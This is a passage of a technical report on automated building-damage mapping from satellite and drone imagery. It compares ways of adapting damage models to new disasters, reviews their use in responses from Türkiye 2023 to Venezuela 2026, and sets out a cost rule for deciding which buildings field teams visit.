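Labels from the new event remove this obstacle, because they carry information about P(y|x) that the images lack. If analysts check n buildings chosen at random from the whole map, the share graded correctly in the sample differs from the true share by more than ε with a probability of at most

2e^(−2nε²)

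For 200 buildings and a difference of 10 percentage points, this is under 4%. The bound, Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any hazard, region, sensor or damage share, and it needs no assumption about how the new disaster differs from past ones. The impossibility argument therefore applies mainly to forecasts made before anyone has labelled data from the new event.

If analysts label damage from the image, the labels measure only agreement on visible damage, and the two imaginary earthquakes remain indistinguishable until someone enters a building. A random sample also covers only the area it was drawn from. When analysts run the model on the next city, or on an image from another satellite, they can only forecast its accuracy there until they check a new sample.

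## Adapting the model to the new disaster

When a check shows that a model does badly on a new disaster, the mapping service can discard the map or adapt the model. Resetting thresholds changes only how the model's outputs become damage classes, while the methods below change the network itself. They differ mainly in the data they need. Some need only unlabelled images of the new disaster, which the service already has, and others need an analyst to label buildings first.

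### Recomputing the network's internal statistics

Most image networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. Each channel passes through

output = γ × (input − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and training determines the scale γ and the shift β. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of both. The finished model applies these stored averages to every new image. If the new images are much hazier than the old ones, the averages don't fit, and later layers receive numbers outside their usual range.

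Adaptive batch normalization replaces the stored averages in three steps:

1. Run the new event's images through the trained network.
2. Compute each channel's mean and standard deviation over those images.
3. Use these values in place of the stored ones when making the map.

This needs no labels and no further training, but Benson and Ecker point out a flaw when the training data mix several disasters. Suppose a channel averages 2 in one training event and 6 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Over a batch drawn equally from both, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so normalization shrinks a difference of 1 between two roofs to 0.45. On a single new event with a standard deviation of 1, the same difference stays at 1. Later layers then receive differences more than twice as large as in training. Benson and Ecker therefore drew each training batch from a single disaster,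 so that training matched later use.

They also tried stochastic weight averaging, which needs no data from the new event. Late in training, a network's weights tend to move among several settings that work about equally well. Averaging these settings often makes the network less sensitive to changes in the data. The table shows xView2 scores on unseen events.

| | Almost half of xBD held out | Two or three events held out |
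|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 network | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| + weight averaging | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| + adaptive normalization | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| + both | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Dual-HRNet | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| + weight averaging | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| + adaptive normalization | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| + both | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On the harsher split, the two methods together halved the first network's loss on unseen events. In the right-hand column, which is closer to real use, the improvement was 0.05 for the weaker network and at most 0.02 for the stronger one, which is no more than the variation between test sets.

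Adaptive normalization could also hide damage when damage is very common. If a channel responds to rubble and nearly every building is rubble, subtracting the new mean, which includes the rubble, makes a collapsed house look ordinary. Benson and Ecker didn't test for this effect, but computing the statistics over a wider area that includes undamaged districts should reduce it.

### Training on the model's own predictions

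Pseudo-labelling goes further and retrains the network. The service runs the old model on the new images, keeps its most confident predictions and trains the model on them as if they were true labels, often in several rounds. This can work because the confident predictions include buildings that are easy to classify even under the new conditions. If the model can detect flattened houses through haze, training on them adapts it to how rubble looks in haze, and it may then detect a damaged house that it was previously unable to classify with confidence.

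The danger is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own errors. For a building with pseudo-label k, the training loss is

−log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Training raises p_k whether or not the label is right. A few scattered errors do limited harm, because correct labels on similar buildings outweigh them. Systematic errors are worse. Suppose a model trained on US houses marks intact tiled roofs as damaged with a confidence of 0.95. Every tiled roof in the new training set is then labelled "damaged", and retraining might raise the confidence to 0.99. A service that monitors only confidence would conclude that the model had improved.

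The winning team in the BRIGHT Challenge filtered its pseudo-labels to limit this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, the team removed predictions that did not fit the type of disaster scene, added the remaining confident ones to the training data, and retrained the model. Because the filter assumes that damage will fit the disaster type, it could remove correct labels for the few houses that were only partly burnt in a fire expected to destroy most of them.

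The team raised its mAP on the unseen disasters from 0.110 to 0.182 by adding pseudo-labels, fusing three models and merging overlapping outlines in a new way. Fusing models often raises a score by itself, so it is unknown how much the pseudo-labels contributed. Chen and colleagues also note that the challenge did not measure confirmation bias. The team needed only one graphics card, but training several models repeatedly takes time that responders may not have.

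### Adding a general segmentation model

Ahn, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Disaster Damage Assessment via Change Detection with Vision Foundation Model*, bring in evidence from outside the damage model. Their method, DAVI, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on a vast collection of images to outline objects of any kind. DAVI works as follows:

1. A damage model trained on past events marks the pixels that it classifies as damaged.
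2. SAM, given the word "building", assigns a confidence to each building before and after the disaster. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 suggests that the building has been destroyed.
3. DAVI chooses how large a fall counts as damage by finding the value that agrees best with the damage model's map.
4. A pixel gets the pseudo-label "damaged" if either map marks it. If the damage model found no damage anywhere in an image, DAVI discards all the marks in that image.
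5. A copy of the damage model trains on the pseudo-labels. DAVI updates them where the copy predicts damage consistently across altered versions of the image.

Ahn and colleagues trained a damage model on California's Woolsey fire and the Nepal floods, then tested several ways of adapting it without labels. They scored each by F1 for damaged pixels.

| | Santa Rosa fire | Hurricane Harvey | Palu tsunami |
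|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.628 | 0.089 | 0.051 |
| TENT | 0.308 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Training on its own predictions | 0.726 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| DAVI | 0.748 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| Upper reference ("oracle") | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.599 |

Pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its own predictions, helped on the fire, where the model already worked fairly well. Scores fell slightly on the hurricane and the tsunami, where it had failed. The method seems to need a model that is already mostly right.

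TENT made the model worse on all three disasters. It trains the network to make more certain predictions on the new images, whether or not they are correct. When damaged pixels are rare, the easiest way to increase certainty may be to label doubtful pixels as undamaged. On the fire, recall fell from 0.51 to 0.19, while overall accuracy fell only from 0.990 to 0.986.

DAVI was the best label-free method on every disaster, and its advantage was largest where the original model had failed. But it can still repeat that model's errors, because it discards whatever SAM found in an image if the damage model found nothing there. Snow or a steep viewing angle could also lower SAM's confidence. Ahn and colleagues tested DAVI's separate parts only on the fire, where adding SAM made little difference, so it is less certain why DAVI succeeded on the other two disasters.

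DAVI was also applied to images of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, and a random tenth of the 1,648 image pairs was labelled to check its predictions. DAVI's F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.36 for the self-trained model and 0.42 for another adaptation method.

### Labelling only damaged buildings

After a fire, an analyst can mark 50 burnt houses much faster than they can label every building in a district. The other buildings remain unlabelled, and treating them all as undamaged can produce many wrong labels. In one area burnt by the 2025 Palisades fire, 65% of the buildings were damaged. If a service drew 2,000 unlabelled buildings at random from that area and labelled them all undamaged, about 1,300 of the labels would be wrong.

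Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled buildings as a mixture instead:

P(x) = π × P(x|damaged) + (1 − π) × P(x|undamaged)

The labelled buildings show what damaged buildings in the mixture look like, so the method can infer what the undamaged ones look like. *Building Damage Mapping with Self-Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Xia, Yokoya and Adriano, 2021) applied the idea to a hurricane and two tsunamis. Many versions require π, the share of damaged buildings, to be known in advance.

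Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, avoid that requirement and also use what a model has learned from past disasters. Their method, PANDA, keeps the old model's final classifier fixed and retrains the layers that produce its features. In each round, it compares every unlabelled building with the average features of the two classes and records which is closer. The record is a running average,

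new record = 0.9 × old record + 0.1 × latest result

starting at 0.5. If a building is closer to "damaged" in one round, its record rises only to 0.55, so one error has little effect. A second classifier, trained partly on these records, supplies pseudo-labels only when it is confident. Its confident "undamaged" labels don't overwrite the records, so PANDA can reverse an early mistake. This is a direct safeguard against confirmation bias.

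Wang and colleagues tested PANDA on three xBD disasters, with 400 labelled damaged buildings from each. Without adaptation, F1 was between 0.30 and 0.41. With PANDA, it was 0.92 for the Joplin tornado, 0.83 for the Lower Puna volcano and 0.91 for the Santa Rosa fire. Wang and colleagues removed the other two tornadoes from the training data and describe Joplin as an entirely unseen type of disaster. That description is a little too strong, because the training data still included hurricanes, whose winds also tear off roofs.

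Label-free adaptation can be unpredictable. In the same experiments, one such method, TPDS, raised F1 on the volcano from 0.30 to 0.76 but lowered it on the Santa Rosa fire from 0.41 to 0.24.

For the 2025 Los Angeles fires, Wang and colleagues used far fewer labels:

| Method | Labels from the fire | F1, Eaton | F1, Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| DCPL, a label-free method | None | 0.625 | 0.718 |
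| Unlabelled buildings treated as undamaged | 50 damaged | 0.149 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 25 damaged, 25 undamaged | 0.529 | 0.411 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 50 damaged, 50 undamaged | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| PANDA | 50 damaged | 0.933 | 0.835 |

The unadapted model labelled almost every building undamaged. Some of that failure may have come from a badly placed threshold, which a service could fix more easily, so the improvement over no adaptation probably exaggerates PANDA's value. Supervised training is a fairer comparison. PANDA clearly beat it with the same number of labels, but on the Palisades fire its lead over 100 ordinary labels was small. With 400 damaged buildings, its F1 on that fire rose to 0.92. The reference labels are expert-corrected versions of maps that Microsoft published during the fires, so they may retain some of the maps' errors.

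Finding 50 damaged buildings is quick only if damage is common or concentrated. In Mandalay, where fewer than one building in 500 was damaged, an analyst searching at random would have to check more than 25,000 buildings. Analysts are also likely to mark the most obvious damage, and Wang and colleagues note that such methods may struggle with kinds of damage absent from the labelled set. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses a related method to adapt a foundation model with 300 labelled damaged buildings and 5,000 unlabelled ones.

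### A new model for one scene: Rolling Fork

A service can also train a new damage model for the current scene instead of transferring an existing one. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Microsoft team did this with the American Red Cross. On 24 March 2023, a tornado killed 16 people in Mississippi and did its worst damage in the town of Rolling Fork. A satellite took a clear image the next day, and on 26 March the team gave the Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings.

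The workflow used only the image from after the tornado:

1. The team took building footprints from an existing map.
2. It labelled 250 randomly chosen buildings as damaged or not damaged and kept them for checking the model.
3. It outlined 153 separate training examples: 48 damaged buildings, 71 undamaged ones and 34 patches of background.
4. It fine-tuned a pretrained network on those examples and ran it on the whole image, assigning each pixel to one of the three classes.
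5. For each footprint, it calculated the percentage of the area classified as damaged.

If the result is poor, the analysts add labels and train again. The whole process took less than two hours for the scene.

The Red Cross later supplied damage grades for 909 addresses from its ground survey, and the team matched 830 of them to buildings. With major damage and destruction both counted as "damaged", precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.80. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from a comparison with ground inspections.

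The model was much better at finding destroyed buildings than those with major damage. When only destroyed buildings counted as damaged, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.90. Of every 100 buildings the model flagged, about 84 were destroyed and two had major damage. The recall figures imply that there were about 14 buildings with major damage for every 100 flagged, so the model missed most of them. Its map would have been good for locating destroyed houses but not for estimating repairs.

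Rolling Fork was also a small town with a clear image and obvious damage. A map made the same way after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye did worse. Its recall was only 43% in the health-facility study that *HASTE* cites, partly because rubble outside a building's footprint didn't count towards that building's damage.

The HASTE platform, which grew out of the Rolling Fork work, lets analysts draw a rough outline around an area with no visible damage, and training penalises any damage predicted inside it. This is the reverse of positive-unlabelled learning, since the undamaged labels are the easy ones to collect. The method is useful when damage is rare and false alarms are the main problem.

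HASTE also has a faster method that doesn't retrain a network. A pretrained network turns each building into a fixed list of features, and an analyst labels a few buildings by clicking on them. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each feature, then scores the remaining buildings within seconds. On xBD, a few dozen labels per disaster gave an average AUC of 0.84 with the best features. With 5% of the labels it was 0.89, about the same as a ResNet50 fine-tuned on all the labels (0.88). These tests used labels from the disaster being mapped, and xBD's building footprints fit its images better than a responder's footprints usually would.

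### Fine-tuning an existing damage model

SKAI, a system from Google and the World Food Programme, combines analysts' labels with pseudo-labels. Cioppa and colleagues describe its two training techniques, MixMatch and FixMatch. In FixMatch, the network first classifies a lightly altered image, such as a flipped one. If the prediction has high confidence, that class becomes the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. MixMatch averages the network's predictions over several altered copies of an image, sharpens the average into a more definite label, and blends labelled and unlabelled images. The network trains on the analysts' labels at the same time, which limits how much it reinforces its own errors.

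SKAI used only a fraction of the labels but performed nearly as well as a model trained on all of them when assessing damage from the Santa Rosa fire, an earthquake in Haiti and the war in Aleppo. Cioppa and colleagues caution that some biases remained and that unlabelled images alone can't remove them.

In *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation*, Mouradi and Kshirsagar (2026) fine-tuned the winning xView2 entry for Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Without labels from Ida, the model's macro F1 was 0.174. It found buildings well, with an F1 of 0.87, but its F1 was 0.004 for minor damage, 0.048 for major damage and zero for destroyed buildings. Fine-tuning raised the macro F1 to 0.555 in the best version.

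Those two versions also processed the images differently. With the same processing, fine-tuning raised macro F1 from 0.174 to 0.524. This gain may still overstate the benefit, because the unadapted network received images with altered edges and contrast, unlike those it had trained on. In an earlier study of the same hurricane dataset, which Mouradi and Kshirsagar cite, F1 scores average 0.27 without adaptation and only 0.31 with labelled fine-tuning, so labels don't guarantee a large improvement.

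The Ida experiment also needed far more than a few labels. The dataset has 87 image pairs, and about 70 went into training. That left only about nine for testing, too few for stable results on rare classes. Among the fine-tuned versions, F1 for destroyed buildings ranged from zero to 0.52, depending on the image processing.

Much smaller samples can help. Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, adapted ChangeMamba to war damage in six areas of Ukraine. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes a layer's weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

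W = W₀ + s × A × B

If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, A can be 1,000 by 8 and B can be 8 by 1,000, while s is a fixed scale. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which saves computing and leaves less capacity to memorise a few buildings. Gapp and colleagues report substantial gains from labelling 12 buildings per damage class, which took 30 minutes. Fine-tuning also raised F1 for damage by up to 40% in cities outside the fine-tuning data.

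Labels can still make a model worse. *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced the dataset of the same name, tests networks with and without a minimal labelled sample from a new event. The sample usually improved the score by a few points out of 100, but one network's score fell from 35.3 to 29.2 on one event. Fine-tuning also lowered the score for Joplin in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. A very small sample may not represent the rest of the event, so the service should compare the old and new models on labelled buildings outside the sample before replacing the map.

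### Time, labels and the risk of a worse map

| Approach | Labels from the event | Work during the response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive normalization | None | One extra pass over the images | Widespread damage looks ordinary |
| Pseudo-labelling | None | Retraining, often in several rounds | The model reinforces its own errors |
| DAVI | None | Running SAM on both images, then retraining | Images where the old model finds nothing |
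| Positive-unlabelled (PANDA) | 50–400 damaged buildings | Labelling, then 25,000 training steps | Labels cover only obvious damage |
| SKAI | Some of both classes | Labelling and training | Remaining bias in the pseudo-labels |
| Fine-tuning a damage model | From 12 buildings per class to about 70 image pairs | Labelling from 30 minutes, then training | A sample unlike the rest of the event |
| New model for each scene | About 150 outlines | Under two hours at Rolling Fork | Partial damage, and poor transfer to other scenes |
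| Logistic regression on fixed features | A few dozen buildings | Computing features, then seconds per update | Footprints that don't fit the image |

The labelled methods still require some of the labelling that automation was supposed to remove, but judging by the measured times, they take much less time than grading every building by hand. Gapp and colleagues cite an estimate by Valentijn and colleagues that one person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour. At that rate, grading Rolling Fork's 1,347 buildings would have taken more than 13 hours instead of under two. After the 2023 earthquakes, grading only the 160,000 or so buildings reported as damaged or destroyed would have taken 1,600 hours.

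The extra delay is also short compared with the wait for a usable image and the ten hours that Copernicus allows for grading damage by eye. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, the image was available to the Microsoft team at 9 a.m., and the team delivered its assessment by 1 p.m.

The objection is stronger for very large disasters. Robinson and colleagues train a model separately for each satellite scene, because the light, viewing angle and cloud differ. Twenty scenes at two hours each would take 40 hours, although several analysts could share the work. A service could first send out a provisional map from a label-free method, provided it marks the map as unchecked.

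Label-free methods save less labelling than they appear to. TENT and TPDS both made some maps much worse, so a service still needs labels to check whether adaptation has helped. Analysts who are already labelling a random sample to measure accuracy can label a few dozen more buildings for training with little extra work. They must keep the two sets separate, because a model can do well on the buildings it was trained on without having improved elsewhere.

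### When no example of the damage exists yet

All the label-free methods depend to some extent on the old model recognising damage. If that model was trained only on storms and fires and labels every building hit by an explosion as intact, the pseudo-labels will also be "intact". Of these methods, DAVI has the best chance of helping, because SAM may no longer recognise a wrecked building as a building. But a building with blown-out windows and a sound roof would still look like a building.

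One option is to create training examples in advance. *Robust Disaster Assessment from Aerial Imagery Using Text to Image Synthetic Data* (Kalluri, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate aerial views of damaged buildings for regions without labels. Gapp and colleagues trained a model on computer-rendered scenes of damage, then fine-tuned it on data from Ukraine. Synthetic images can include things absent from xBD, but only in forms that the image generator can produce or the scene's designers could anticipate.

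Labels from the new event are more dependable, and the Ukrainian results show that a few can be enough for a kind of damage missing from xBD. An analyst still has to find the first examples. Choosing buildings at random is inefficient when the new damage is rare, and choosing them by the old model's damage score would tend to miss damage that the model doesn't recognise. HASTE's developers found in early experiments that when labels were few, spreading the first ones across buildings with different features worked better than choosing at random. An analyst is then more likely to look at an unusual group of buildings early.

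Ground inspectors could label some collapsed buildings with unbroken roofs, and a model might then learn to recognize similar damage from shorter shadows or a slight tilt. If the image contains no such cue, more labels from it won't help, and the service needs a different sensor or a visit to the building.

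## Checks and fallbacks in real responses

Governments and aid agencies have used automatic damage maps in dozens of responses since 2023, usually with a warning that someone should confirm the damage on the ground. Few of these organisations later published a comparison of the maps with ground inspections, so the evidence is better on how they handled doubtful maps than on how accurate the maps were.

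### Türkiye, 2023

After the February earthquakes, Microsoft mapped damage in four cities for the Turkish disaster agency AFAD, using satellite images from the first three days. *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of damaged or destroyed buildings at 3,849. Google and the World Food Programme separately mapped the region with their own model.

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, later laid both maps over health facilities in three of the cities. They had reference data for 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Judging by their percentages, seven of these were damaged, and each map found three of them.

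| | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's map | Found by Google's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dialysis centres | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Two members of the study team assessed the hospitals by consensus from satellite images, while the Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied information from the ground about the dialysis centres. The maps therefore agreed much better with judgements made from images than with reports from people who knew the state of the building. If Microsoft's three correct flags had fallen at random among the seven damaged facilities, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that all three were hospitals. But hospitals are also larger, which may make them easier to locate and grade, and seven facilities is a very small sample. The 95% interval for overall recall runs from 10% to 82%.

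The team reviewed overhead images of 50 facilities and found 11 where at least one map was wrong about the damage. Six of the 11 had collapsed into obvious rubble, so a person checking the maps before release could have caught those errors.

Other groups held back doubtful results. Four days after the earthquakes, the disaster research institute of Japan's Tohoku University, IRIDeS (2023), published a preliminary count for the town of İslahiye. It listed 148 of 5,252 buildings as collapsed, 3,561 as still standing (damaged or not), and 1,543 (29%) as "to be confirmed". The German Aerospace Center left its model's output out of its public viewer, and its experts drew maps by hand.

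People on the ground made the final assessment. According to the World Bank, 7,328 experts working under the environment ministry assessed the damage building by building. The ministry's data cover about 1.3 million buildings, or roughly 180 per expert.

Voelker and colleagues' engineering mission could survey only a small sample of buildings, so it used satellite maps to pick districts with a mixture of damage and avoid those where the buildings were all intact or all destroyed. The engineers graded each sampled building themselves, so a wrong map would have made the sample less varied but would not have changed the grades.

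### Hurricanes Debby and Helene, 2024

In Florida, drone crews from Florida State University took the images, and the Texas A&M University researchers who built the model ran it remotely. Manzini and colleagues report that the model graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes over the two storms, and that the researchers inspected every output before sending it to emergency managers.

After the inspection, the team withheld one map, of Dekle Beach, because the image's resolution was much lower than the model needed and they judged the output invalid. The total of 415 buildings appears to include the 46 at Dekle Beach. If so, emergency managers received labels for at most 369.

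Computing time was a small part of the delay. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini and colleagues describe waiting about a day between hearing that images existed and receiving them. After Helene, a crew delivered one set of images by hand, so the model could not run on it until the field teams had gone home. Some managers couldn't use the results because the maps needed specialist software, and the one specialist at an operations centre during Debby was soon overloaded, so the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

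Neither paper measures how many of the delivered labels were correct, and *Challenges and Research Directions* states that it is not a study of accuracy. The inspection is therefore the only evidence that the released maps were sound.

### Myanmar and Jamaica, 2025

After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Microsoft's analysis of Mandalay showed 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and another 1,524 with 20% to 80%. Fortune (2025) reports that the company called the map a preliminary guide that needed verification on the ground. Juan Lavista Ferres of Microsoft told the magazine that disasters, places and satellite images differ too much for one model to work everywhere. For this reason, Microsoft's HASTE platform trains a new model on each scene.

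Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, was a larger test because two systems covered it. Microsoft mapped four areas. In one of them, Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings, and the map marked these as unknown. Analysts then labelled a validation sample, on which *HASTE* reports 96% recall and 82% precision in Black River, and 86% and 71% in Montego Bay. These figures measure only agreement with the analysts' labels of visible damage.

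The report for Black River estimated that 31,000 buildings were damaged, or 62% of those large enough to assess. That implies about 50,000 such buildings, but cloud left only about 45,000 visible. The estimate therefore seems to include some hidden buildings, and it is right only if they were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones.

The second system belongs to DISHA, a project led by UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' innovation lab. The UN Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, has used it since late 2025 in 11 activations across nine countries. The system runs a Google model. Analysts can validate a sample of the output, and can also label buildings to fine-tune the model. For Melissa, the system gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings.

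UNOSAT then compared the results with damage assessments that analysts had made by hand. The similarity scores were between 0.84 and 0.94, and UN Global Pulse treats anything above 0.8 as good enough for operations. For Saint Elizabeth parish, where the score was 0.91, UNOSAT compared maps of damage density. The score is an r², which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If the model had found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every district, r² would still be 1. A high score is therefore good evidence that the map showed the worst-hit districts correctly, but weak evidence about the total number of damaged buildings or the condition of any single house. The model mainly detects severe damage, which UNOSAT allowed for in the comparison.

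The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the results to estimate that the storm had left 4.8 million tonnes of debris, and a district map suits that kind of estimate. Jamaica's prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to parliament.

### Venezuela, 2026

Two strong earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast on 24 June 2026. Two days later, Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reported that Microsoft had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the town of Catia La Mar. The later HASTE assessment covered about 72,000 buildings along the La Guaira coast. It flagged 8,400 as damaged and marked 3,000 as unknown because of cloud. Where overlapping satellite scenes produced different results, the team kept the disagreement on the map as a sign of uncertainty.

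Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) summarises Microsoft's own account from September. Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to decide which areas to help first, and the UN's humanitarian office shared it with other organisations. Microsoft's documentation describes the maps as preliminary signals that people need to validate. *HASTE* gives precision and recall for the Jamaican maps but none for Venezuela, and reports no comparison with ground inspections there.

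Responders also received a preliminary NASA estimate, based on radar images, that more than 58,000 buildings were likely damaged or destroyed, as Pandey (2026) reports in *Satellite Data*. The estimate covered the whole country and used a different method, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 8,400.

UNDP released its estimates in stages, with a national overview on 26 June and a first debris estimate of 1.2 million tonnes three days later (UNDP, *The power of data*, 2026). UNDP stated in every report that field inspections had to validate the figures. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, an increase of 75%. The calculation combines damage detection with engineering assumptions about buildings, so the increase doesn't show how many damaged buildings the first maps missed.

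### The Florida drone system in late 2026

The Texas A&M system, now called CLARKE, has moved towards routine use. Texas A&M (2026) reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on it by November 2026. The best recent test is a May exercise in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent in images of nine sites. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE's building model scored 0.834 on 320 buildings. They call the model mature and expect it to do well in new places.

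The score is a micro F1, which equals the share of buildings labelled correctly when each building gets one label. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that marked every building undamaged could have scored up to 0.90. The exercise shows that the model raises fairly few false alarms in unfamiliar places, including Missouri, but provides very little evidence about how often it misses damage. Manzini and colleagues say the exercise tested the workflow well but the model poorly. CLARKE had also transferred badly to images from mountainous Pennsylvania after Debby.

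Because there was little damage, the exercise was a useful test of whether CLARKE's road model would overestimate it. The model labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. At one site it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Tree shadows, dark tar and road lines that didn't match the images caused errors. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road model is not ready for operations. In an announcement the following month, Texas A&M still described the system as helping crews find routes around damaged roads.

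### Errors that survive an inspection

Inspection before release works well for mistakes that a person can see in the image, such as footprints over the wrong roofs or rubble labelled as a sound house, but it can't correct the label on a building whose damage doesn't show. In Antakya, about 73% of the damage was visible in satellite images. At that rate, a reviewer who caught every visible error would still leave about 27 of every 100 damaged buildings marked intact.

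A second reviewer with the same image doesn't help with those 27, however careful. The check needs new evidence, such as a drone photograph of the walls, a radar measurement, a call from a resident or an engineer's visit. In Türkiye, for example, a review based only on satellite images might have passed Microsoft's map, which marked all 13 of the dialysis centres as undamaged.

Analysts can also check a smaller share of the labels as maps grow. At 100 buildings an hour, reviewing 415 labels takes about four hours, but reviewing the 385,000 in Jamaica would take 3,850, so analysts can check only samples and overall patterns.

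The reviewer's skill matters too. Manzini and colleagues say that a data manager skilled in machine learning needs to review the results, and that a casual glance isn't enough. This conflicts with their other main recommendation, to run the model on laptops in the field. In the exercise, sending images to the data manager took about an hour, even with working networks. Processing them in the field would save that hour, but the drone crew may have nobody qualified to review the results. The researchers hope a later version of the model will flag unfamiliar situations itself.

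### Coarser maps, staged release and withheld results

When labels for single buildings are doubtful, an agency can instead publish the share of damaged buildings in each small area. Ramachandran and colleagues tried this with cells of 0.125 km² and treated every facility in the worst-hit quarter of cells as probably damaged. Microsoft's map flagged five of the seven damaged facilities this way, up from three, but its false alarms rose from two to four. Google's recall rose from 43% to 57%.

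Averaging helps because scattered errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that affect a whole district. For example, if all of a neighbourhood's apartment blocks have collapsed under unbroken roofs, its cell looks safe. Ranking cells by quarters is also flawed, because it marks about a quarter of them whether the city is barely damaged or mostly ruined.

Staged release lets people act early on a rough figure and correct it later. The correction can't undo decisions already based on that figure, and the approach works only if the correction reaches everyone who has the original. The first map may also cover only part of the disaster area. On 26 June, a town outside Catia La Mar could be missing from Microsoft's map because nobody had analysed it, and a hurried reader might assume it was undamaged.

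The later map isn't always better, either. Microsoft mapped damage in Toamasina, Madagascar, twice after Cyclone Gezani, in February and March 2026. Many buildings marked as damaged in the first map were marked as undamaged in the second. *HASTE* lists repair, clean-up, changed visibility and disagreement between the two models as possible reasons, but has no way to distinguish them.

Withholding a map prevents people from acting on its errors, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The Dekle Beach image was visibly too coarse, but a problem would be much harder to notice in a sharp image of an unfamiliar kind of damage. Responders can instead withhold results for single buildings by marking them as unknown, which keeps the rest of the map in use, though people may treat "unknown" as "probably fine".

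Returning to human analysts removes mistakes peculiar to the model, such as reading a shadow as damage. But analysts who use the same satellite image are slower than the model and also miss damage the image doesn't show. Only inspectors on the ground avoid both the model's errors and the image's limits, and in Türkiye that took thousands of people.

### When a building is worth a visit

A team leader with a doubtful map still has to decide where to go. Let p be the chance that a building is damaged, V the cost of visiting it and M the cost of missing it if it is damaged. Skipping the building costs p × M on average, and visiting costs V. A visit is therefore worthwhile when

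p > V / M

If a miss is as bad as 20 visits, a building is worth visiting when p is above 1/20, or 5%. The label on the map matters only through its effect on p, so a building marked "intact" can still be worth a visit.

In Black River, 62 of every 100 assessed buildings were damaged. The map had a recall of 96%, so it correctly flagged 59.5 of them and missed 2.5. Its precision was 82%, so it must have flagged about 72.6 buildings in all and marked the other 27.4 intact. The 2.5 missed buildings were therefore 9% of those marked intact. The table gives the same calculation for other maps.

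| Map | Damaged overall | Recall | Precision | Damaged among those marked intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health facilities in Türkiye, Microsoft | 18% | 0.43 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Black River, Jamaica | 62% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | 49% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 17% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, February | 55% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 5% |

At a threshold of 5%, none of these maps would clearly justify skipping the buildings marked intact. The maps would only help a team decide which buildings to visit first. The health-facility figure comes from four missed facilities among 33, so the true value could be from about 3% to 28%. The other three figures include only visible damage, so the real shares are probably higher. High recall does not make it safe to skip buildings marked intact, because where most buildings are damaged, even a small fraction of misses can make up a large share of the few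 buildings left unflagged.

An average can also hide groups that need different treatment. In the earlier sampling example, 5% of the 9,000 unflagged buildings were damaged, but the share was 35% in a group of 1,000 and 1.25% among the rest. Under the rule, teams visit the 1,000 but not the other 8,000, which leaves about 100 damaged buildings unvisited. At these costs, skipping the 8,000 is the better choice because visiting them would cost four times as much as missing the 100.

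Buildings whose condition is unknown often belong near the top of the list of buildings to check. If the buildings under cloud in Black River were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones, 62% of them were damaged, about seven times the rate among buildings marked intact.

The rule works only if there are enough teams for every worthwhile visit. When there aren't, teams should start where p × M is largest per hour, which can put a hospital with a 10% chance of damage ahead of a shed with a 90% chance. Once a team is in a street, visiting the house next door may cost a fifth as much, which lowers its threshold from 5% to 1%. If people are trapped, M falls with time because a late visit prevents little of the loss.

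The hardest number to supply is p, because it has to include damage that the image doesn't show. Visiting a few dozen randomly chosen buildings that were marked intact would give a rough estimate.

### Who pays for a false "no damage"

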